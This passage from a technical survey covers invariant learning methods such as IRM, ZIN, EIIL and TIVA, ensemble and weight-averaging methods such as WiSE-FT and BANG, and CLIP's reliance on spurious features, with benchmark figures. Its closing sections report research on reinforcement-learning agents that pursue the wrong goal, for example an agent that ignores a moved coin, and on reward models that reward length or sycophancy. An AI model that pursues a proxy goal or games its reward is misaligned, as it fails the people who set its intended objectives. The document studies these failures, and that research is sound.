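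The published implementation is simpler. It replaces the bracket with a squared gradient, as in IRMv1. It also learns $\rho$ while the main model trains by ERM, then fixes $\rho$ for the invariant stage. In practice, ZIN therefore also depends on an ERM model to bring out the spurious feature. Its advantage over EIIL is that $\rho$ takes only $Z$ as input, which limits the partitions it can construct.

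Whether this limit is the right one depends on two conditions. They use the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains given $X$. It equals the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier using $X$ can reach.

- **Invariance preserving:** $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$. To someone who knows the invariant features, no grouping by $Z$ reveals anything more about the label.
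- **Non-invariance distinguishing:** for each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is some $\rho$ with $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$. Some grouping by $Z$ shows that the feature's relation to the label changes.

If the preserving condition fails, some partition makes the invariant features look unstable, and a large $\lambda$ removes at least some of them from the model. If the distinguishing condition fails, some spurious feature never incurs a penalty, and the model keeps it because it lowers the loss. Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features, provided the classifier is flexible enough, each feature adds some information about the label, and adding features never cancels a spurious feature's penalty. The proof covers selection among given variables, and a further result covers linear mixtures of them,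 but there is no guarantee for general non-linear feature extractors. The necessity results apply only to ZIN's objective, so a different method might work under other conditions.

The preserving condition explains why $Z$ must not be an effect of the label. In the extreme case $Z$ is the label itself, and $\rho$ can put all the 0s in one environment and all the 1s in the other. The label is then certain within each environment regardless of the features, so even shape incurs a penalty. An effect of the label gives less information about it and causes a weaker version of the same problem. A direct cause of the label is also unsuitable, because it holds information about the label that the other causes lack. Suppose a hospital receives the sickest patients for reasons that their X-rays don't show. The hospital's name then helps to predict the diagnosis even for someone who has read the X-ray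 correctly, so it is unsuitable as auxiliary information.

Recorded environments can fail the distinguishing condition. Liu and colleagues describe two sets of photographs, each with 90% of the cats by water and 90% of the dogs on grass. The photographer's signature goes with cats in one set and with dogs in the other. Comparing the sets shows that the signature is a spurious feature, but not that the background is one too.

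### The size of the penalty in the coloured digits

Let $Z$ be the record of which training environment each digit came from. Adding colour to a classifier that uses shape alone reduces its loss from 0.811 to 0.511 bits, a drop of about 0.30 bits. Fitting a separate classifier to each of the two environments, with both features, would reduce the average loss only to 0.499 bits. The penalty gap is about 0.012 bits, so $\lambda$ must exceed roughly 24 for ZIN to select shape alone.

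A weight this large also magnifies the effect of mistakes in choosing $Z$. At $\lambda = 25$, every 0.01 bits of information that $Z$ provides about the label beyond what shape does adds 0.25 bits to the shape classifier's penalty.

EIIL's ideal split produces a far larger penalty. Within each of its environments colour determines the label completely, so the gap for the two-feature classifier is the full 0.511 bits and any $\lambda$ above about 0.6 is enough. This helps explain how EIIL can beat IRM on the original digits. On MCOLOR, EIIL makes the same split and penalises colour just as heavily, even though colour is the feature to keep there.

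### Experiments with ZIN

In the cleanest test, a simulation, $Z$ is time and the spurious feature becomes less reliable halfway through the training period. In one setting, the invariant feature was right 90% of the time, while the spurious one was right 99.9% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second. Accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 57.3% for ERM, 16.8% for EIIL, 50.0% for HRM, 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM with the true partition. When the spurious feature's reliability fell only from 99.9% to 90%, and the invariant feature was right only 80% of the time, ZIN's worst-case accuracy dropped to 64.7% and its lead over EIIL shrank to five points.

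One version of the experiment tested the conditions directly by using two spatial coordinates, only one of which was related to the shift. ZIN's accuracy in the worst environment was 77.2% with the relevant coordinate and 16.8% with the irrelevant one, close to ERM's 16.6%. When $\rho$ received the inputs and the label instead of $Z$, accuracy was 58.9%.

The remaining experiments used real data. The first task was to predict house prices, training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on those built in the next fifty years, with the year of construction as $Z$. The second was to predict whether the person in a CelebA photograph was smiling, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. The third was to classify land cover from satellite data, training on regions outside Africa and testing on regions inside it.

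| Method | House prices, worst squared error | Smiling, worst accuracy | Land cover, accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.670 | 47.6% | 58.3% |
| LfF | – | 44.4% | 61.7% |
| EIIL | 1.391 | 50.5% | 64.8% |
| HRM | 0.572 | – | – |
| ZIN, best choice of $Z$ | 0.482 | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| IRM, given a partition | 0.682 | 75.0% | – |

ZIN's best scores are higher than those of the other methods without a partition on all three tasks, but they depend heavily on $Z$. For the smiling task, Lin and colleagues used up to seven annotations as $Z$, including age, glasses and blond hair. ZIN scored 47.6% with one annotation, no better than ERM, and 63.5% with four. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is a doubtful choice by the paper's own criteria, since smiling lifts the cheeks and may influence the annotation. The researchers also kept a pre-trained image network frozen in this experiment to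 avoid the overfitting that undermines IRM in large models, which ZIN does not solve.

On land cover, ZIN scored 66.1% using location but only 62.5% using climate variables, below the 64.8% that EIIL reached without auxiliary information. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to a breach of the preserving condition, because climate itself helps to predict what grows in a place. The house price data has no natural partition, so the researchers divided it by hand into ten-year segments for IRM. ZIN beat IRM, but this is only weak evidence of how it would compare with IRM using a good partition.

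### Replies and alternatives

Also in 2022, Huang, Liao and colleagues, in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, objected that ZIN still needs manual work, because people have to find suitable variables and verify them. Their alternative, EDNIL, trains a network with several output heads and assigns each example to the head that predicts it best. It also pushes the environments to be independent of the label, which prevents the degenerate split into 0s and 1s. On census data with an artificial bias, removing this safeguard cut accuracy when the bias was reversed from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. On coloured digits with 20% label noise, EDNIL reached 75.2% accuracy, matching IRM with an ideal partition.

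The complaint about human effort is fair, but Theorem 1 still applies to EDNIL. EDNIL assumes a particular causal graph, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow it. A method that correctly selects shape from pooled coloured digits will also select shape on the mirrored dataset, where shape is the wrong feature.

In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) accept that these methods need prior knowledge and give two criteria that the inferred groups must meet. *Falsity exposure* requires that no part of the spurious information predict the label equally well in every group. *Label balance* requires that the groups contain the labels in the same proportions. EIIL's groups meet both criteria on the coloured digits, but not in general. If an image has two spurious features, such as a colour and a patch, EIIL's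 groups expose the stronger one and can leave the weaker one looking invariant. EIIL's groups also violated label balance on a language dataset, where the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

Their method, SCILL, forms groups within which the reference model's prediction no longer indicates the label, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. On digits with both a colour and a patch, SCILL with the IRM penalty scored 67.5% and EIIL scored 51.0% when the researchers chose settings without test data. EIIL reached 63.6% when they chose settings using test data, so model selection accounted for much of the difference. SCILL's guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only spurious features, and the analysis assumes that invariant and spurious features are independent given the label.

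*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) responds to Lin's own theorem with a method called TIVA, which searches the inputs for features that are statistically independent of the label and uses them as $Z$. This independence can be tested without knowing the causal graph. Instead of requiring someone to choose $Z$, TIVA makes two assumptions. The first is that such features exist and are related to the spurious ones. The second is that the data are *faithful*, meaning that every statistical independence reflects the structure of the causal graph rather than coincidence. Under faithfulness, a variable independent of the label cannot be one of its effects, so the preserving condition holds. Theorem 1 does not apply because it allows explanations that faithfulness excludes.

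However, coincidences are easy to construct when a network can combine features. In the coloured digits, shape and colour agree on 67.5% of images in both classes, so their agreement is independent of the label. But if this agreement defines the environments, shape matches the label 94% of the time where the two agree and 35% where they disagree, which makes the invariant feature look very unstable.

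TIVA's results are mixed. One version, which learns combinations of features, lowered the worst house price error to 0.427, and both versions scored about 68% on land cover, ahead of ZIN. On the smiling task, the two versions scored 60.3% and 45.7%, and the lower score was below ERM's. In the simulation with the smallest change over time, their worst-case accuracy was about 35%, compared with 59.4% for EIIL. Another follow-up Lin worked on, Continuous Invariance Learning, deals with environments that vary continuously, as time does, instead of falling into a few groups.

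### Identification with known environments

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that even knowing the environments does not always identify a single set of invariant features. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), the direct causes of the label form the smallest invariant set, but any larger set that includes them and leaves out the label's effects is also invariant. The extra features do little harm to prediction, since they add nothing for a model that already has the direct causes, but not every invariant feature is a cause. In a simulation from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two possible invariant sets, and a third environment ruled one out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that spurious predictors cannot compensate exactly for an omitted invariant one.

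Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems, some with only two environments, in which an exhaustive search would recover the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data. No polynomial-time algorithm could do so if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. They also show that, in a linear-Gaussian model, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how differently the environments affect the spurious features. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the amount of data needed, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

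*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a practical check on constructed environments. The inputs must carry at least 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) of information about the environment, and the environment should be related to the label only through the inputs. All the partitions tested in the paper passed, the weakest with 0.396 nats. The check is useful for detecting environments that are pure noise, but it is weaker than ZIN's preserving condition, which requires the environment to be related to the label only through the invariant inputs, so a partition by colour would pass the check.

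## Whether robustness requires discarding spurious features

By the time of the doctoral thesis, Lin had come to doubt IRM's premise that a robust model must stop using spurious features. On real photographs, methods built on this premise had rarely beaten ordinary training, but ensembles often had, even though their members all use spurious features.

### The benchmark record

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each divided into several domains (their word for environments). A method's score is its accuracy on one domain after training on the others. They tested ERM and eight other methods, including IRM, with the same networks and the same budget of 20 random hyperparameter settings, training 45,900 networks in all. They concluded that ERM, carefully implemented, was as good as anything available.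 On PACS, which shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their ERM averaged 85.7%, while the best published method had 84.5%. Most earlier work on PACS had used smaller networks, so some of the published gains over ERM may have come from comparing against a weak version of it.

They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. With the coloured digits, for example, the colour rule scores higher than the shape rule on a validation set drawn from the training environments, so choosing by that score picks the wrong model.

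DomainBed is not an ideal test of IRM, however. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the domain changes the images but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog. The relation between background and label may vary between domains, but much of the shift is in the marginal distribution of images, and IRM was designed for shifts in the conditional distribution of labels given images.

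IRM has not done better in recent comparisons. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM averages 81.1% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ERM and 85.5% for Fishr, which aligns training gradients across domains. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also reports that Fishr beats ERM on the harder datasets, though with settings chosen using data from the test domain.

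*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a causal method that gained 2.1 to 4.2 points on three benchmarks with the image network frozen. IRM and REx brought no consistent improvement. With the whole network trained and photographs as the unseen PACS domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Some methods that compare domains can therefore beat ERM, but this depends on the set-up, and IRM seldom does.

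Ensembles have a better record. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), combining the outputs or weights of many trained models beats ERM on these benchmarks and is generally among the best methods, but requires training all of those models (18 in its experiments). In the thesis, Lin says that after the repairs to IRM, invariant features are still not identifiable for non-linear models under large shifts, and performance on large real datasets is inadequate.

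### Two wrong predictions that average to a right one

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* begins with a puzzling result about WiSE-FT, a method by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues. WiSE-FT takes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, and fine-tunes a copy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It then averages the weights of the original and the copy. Lin and the other researchers found that the averaged model correctly classified many images that both the original and the fine-tuned copy got wrong, particularly under distribution shift. Both were right and the averaged model wrong on only about 0.5% of each dataset.

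They explain this with an example of three animals. In the training images, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are dotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
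| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first model predicts "cow" and the second "camel", but averaging their scores gives "dog". Both models give shape some weight, so the scores for "dog" add up, while the wrong scores are split between two animals. The average would misclassify a dotted dog on grass, because both models would give "cow" 0.6.

### Counting votes

The paper's theoretical model has three classes. In training, every spurious feature indicates the right class. Under shift, each spurious feature independently has probability $p$ of indicating a class drawn at random from the three instead. At $p = 0.9$, a spurious feature therefore indicates the right class with probability 0.4 and each wrong class with probability 0.3. Noise is negligible, and each feature a model uses counts as one vote.

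Take a model with two invariant and three spurious features. The true class always has at least two votes. The model is wrong if all three spurious features pick the same wrong class, which has probability $2p^3/27$. If two pick one wrong class and the third picks the other, the vote is tied at two each. This has probability $2p^3/9$, and the model is then right half the time. Its accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{2p^3}{27} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2p^3}{9} = 1 - \frac{5p^3}{27},$$

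or 86.5% at $p = 0.9$. (The main text of the paper prints $1 - p^3/9$, which would be 91.9%, but the proof in its appendix arrives at $5p^3/27$, and its simulation gives 86.6%.)

Now average two such models that have no features in common. The true class has at least four votes, and the ensemble loses outright only if five or six of the six spurious features pick the same wrong class and none picks the right one. Including ties, the accuracy is

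$$1 - \frac{2p^5}{81} - \frac{17p^6}{729},$$

or 97.3% at $p = 0.9$. The error rate falls from 13.5% to 2.7%.

The gain depends on the invariant features as much as on the variety of spurious ones. By the same counting, a single model with six spurious features and only two invariant ones would be right 80.6% of the time, less often than the model with three spurious features. A model that used only the invariant features would almost never be wrong, so even in this theory, discarding the spurious features is best when possible. The ensemble is better than its members and doesn't need a method for telling the two kinds of feature apart.

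The researchers use the same model to explain why averaging weights often works better than averaging outputs. Adding two models' outputs doubles the contribution of a feature that both have learned, while adding their weights quadruples it, because the feature's weight doubles in both the feature extractor and the classifier. The effect is very small when the two models have one invariant and one spurious feature in common and $p = 0.9$, with predicted accuracies of 94.8% for averaging weights and 94.6% for averaging outputs.

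### Thirty-two coloured patches

To test the theory on trained networks, the researchers built MultiColorMNIST, in which each digit comes with 32 coloured patches. In the training set, the colour of every patch matches the digit perfectly. In the test set, each patch has an independent probability $p$ of taking a random colour from a set of ten. In SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches share one colour, so the dataset has only one spurious feature. The table gives test accuracy at $p = 0.8$ for ensembles of small networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

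| Networks in the ensemble | 32 spurious features | One spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

With one spurious feature, the ensemble gains nothing because every network learns that feature. The score of 27.9% is almost exactly the 28% of test images in which the colour is right (20% plus a tenth of the other 80%), which suggests that the networks ignore the digit.

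With 32 patches, each network relies on a different subset, so combining the networks uses more of the patches. A simple vote over all 32 would be right about 90% of the time without using the digit. This is the clearest case in Lin's work of robustness that comes from spurious features, and it depends on the patches failing independently.

### WiSE-FT and BANG on ImageNet

The large-scale test used five variants of ImageNet, among them sketches, artistic renditions and photographs selected because they fool classifiers.

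| Model | ImageNet | Average over five variants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with Mixup and label smoothing | 82.9% | 56.6% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowered it on the ImageNet variants by more than four. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, kept the gain on ImageNet and beat both models on the variants.

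The researchers propose their own improvement, BANG, short for balanced averaging. The vote count assumes that both models are similarly confident, but the fine-tuned model is far too confident under shift. On one variant it was right on 37% of images, with average confidence over 70%, so its mistakes can outweigh the other model's correct answers. BANG fine-tunes with two standard remedies for overconfidence before averaging. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.8, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

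These remedies also improve the fine-tuned model, from 53.8% to 56.6%, which might have explained BANG's lead. To check, the researchers scaled down the ordinary fine-tuned model's share in the average and came close to BANG's scores. This result supports the confidence explanation, although they chose the best scale separately for each test dataset.

The evidence that diversification causes the gain is weaker here than with the patches. Heat maps show the two models attending to different parts of an image, but nobody has labelled which features of ImageNet photographs are spurious. The original CLIP may also contribute invariant features that fine-tuning lost.

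### Average case and worst case

The two theories measure robustness differently. IRM's theory requires low error in every environment that could arise, even the worst, while the ensemble theory averages over environments in which spurious features fail at random.

The two-model ensemble above shows how much these standards differ. If all six spurious features indicate the same wrong class, they outweigh the four invariant features, and the ensemble misclassifies practically every example of the true class. A model restricted to invariant features would still be right. At $p = 0.9$ this agreement occurs about once in 700 draws, so it hardly affects the average. But that rate assumes the features fail independently, and a new camera, a new country or an adversary could change many of them together.

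Averages can also hide such failures in experiments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes this on a version of the coloured digits with three domains. Colour goes with the label in two of them, and the relation is reversed in the third. The standard methods tested had high accuracy in the first two domains and failed in the third. Adding another domain with the reversed relation brought the worst score much closer to the median, but adding another with the usual relation did not.

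The right standard depends on the application. A photo-search service can reasonably aim for average accuracy, but a diagnostic system that fails at one hospital harms that hospital's patients, even if it works well elsewhere.

### Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, so it might have a wide range of features whose errors cancel. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (first titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*), Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this with photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They sorted each animal's photographs by background, then kept the background on which one particular CLIP model did best as the easy group and the one on which it did worst as the hard group. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

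Other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, lost between 9.4 and 24.2 percentage points of accuracy from the easy to the hard group. OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-B/16 network, the kind used for BANG, fell from 73.1% to 56.6%. The same network trained only on ImageNet fell less, from 85.0% to 75.0%.

This does not show that ImageNet models are more robust in general, because the researchers chose the backgrounds for their effect on a CLIP model. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also disputes that reliance on backgrounds explains the whole gap. But the losses across CLIP models suggest that they share some spurious features, and an ensemble of models with the same weakness gains little. More data did not remove this weakness, since a correlation that runs through the whole web will also appear in a larger sample of it. For ViT-B/16, moving from 400 million to about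 two billion images from the same source reduced the loss only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, whereas a carefully filtered collection reduced it to 14.4. Larger networks also did better.

### Learned goals

The papers on BIRM, MAPLE and ZIN study classifiers and regression models and do not discuss an AI system's goals. A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from a badly specified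 reward because the reward here was correct.

A simple version of ZIN's result applies to agents trained on rewards. If the intended goal and a proxy earn the same reward in every training situation, nothing in the training data distinguishes them. Which one the agent learns then depends on the learning algorithm's tendencies. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the original target's colour rather than its shape.

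The analogy fails in two ways. In CoinRun, a level with the coin away from its usual place shows which feature matters, because the reward goes with the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the coloured digits, shape and colour already disagree on a third of the training images, and more pooled images would not reveal which of the two is invariant.

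Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the data do distinguish it from the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting apples, penalised when monsters caught it, and able to pick up shields for protection. It was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training had rewarded apples but never shields, so the data distinguished the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly. ZIN's theorem is about what data can determine, so it does not explain why training misses something the data contain.

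### Reward models

Lin's work comes closer to learned goals in a study of reward models, which developers use to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and an explicit reward model learns to score answers accordingly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips this step and trains the language model $\pi$ on the comparisons directly. The result contains an implicit reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

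$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models, using language models with two to seven billion parameters. On data like the training data, the two picked the preferred answer about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across five settings with distribution shift, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

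The explicit and implicit reward models again performed equally well in training and differed only under distribution shift. This difference also affected the models trained with their rewards. After two further rounds of training with the explicit reward model, a small language model's answers beat GPT-4's in 13.9% of comparisons, against 11.1% with the implicit one.

Other researchers have applied causal ideas to reward models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward-model training to stop the models from rewarding length or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to reduce reliance on length and style. A developer who decides in advance that length should not count has supplied the kind of assumption ZIN's theorem requires, which could not have come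 from the preference data alone.

Lin has also applied the ensemble idea to language models, using model averaging to reduce the "alignment tax", the abilities a model loses when it is trained on human feedback.
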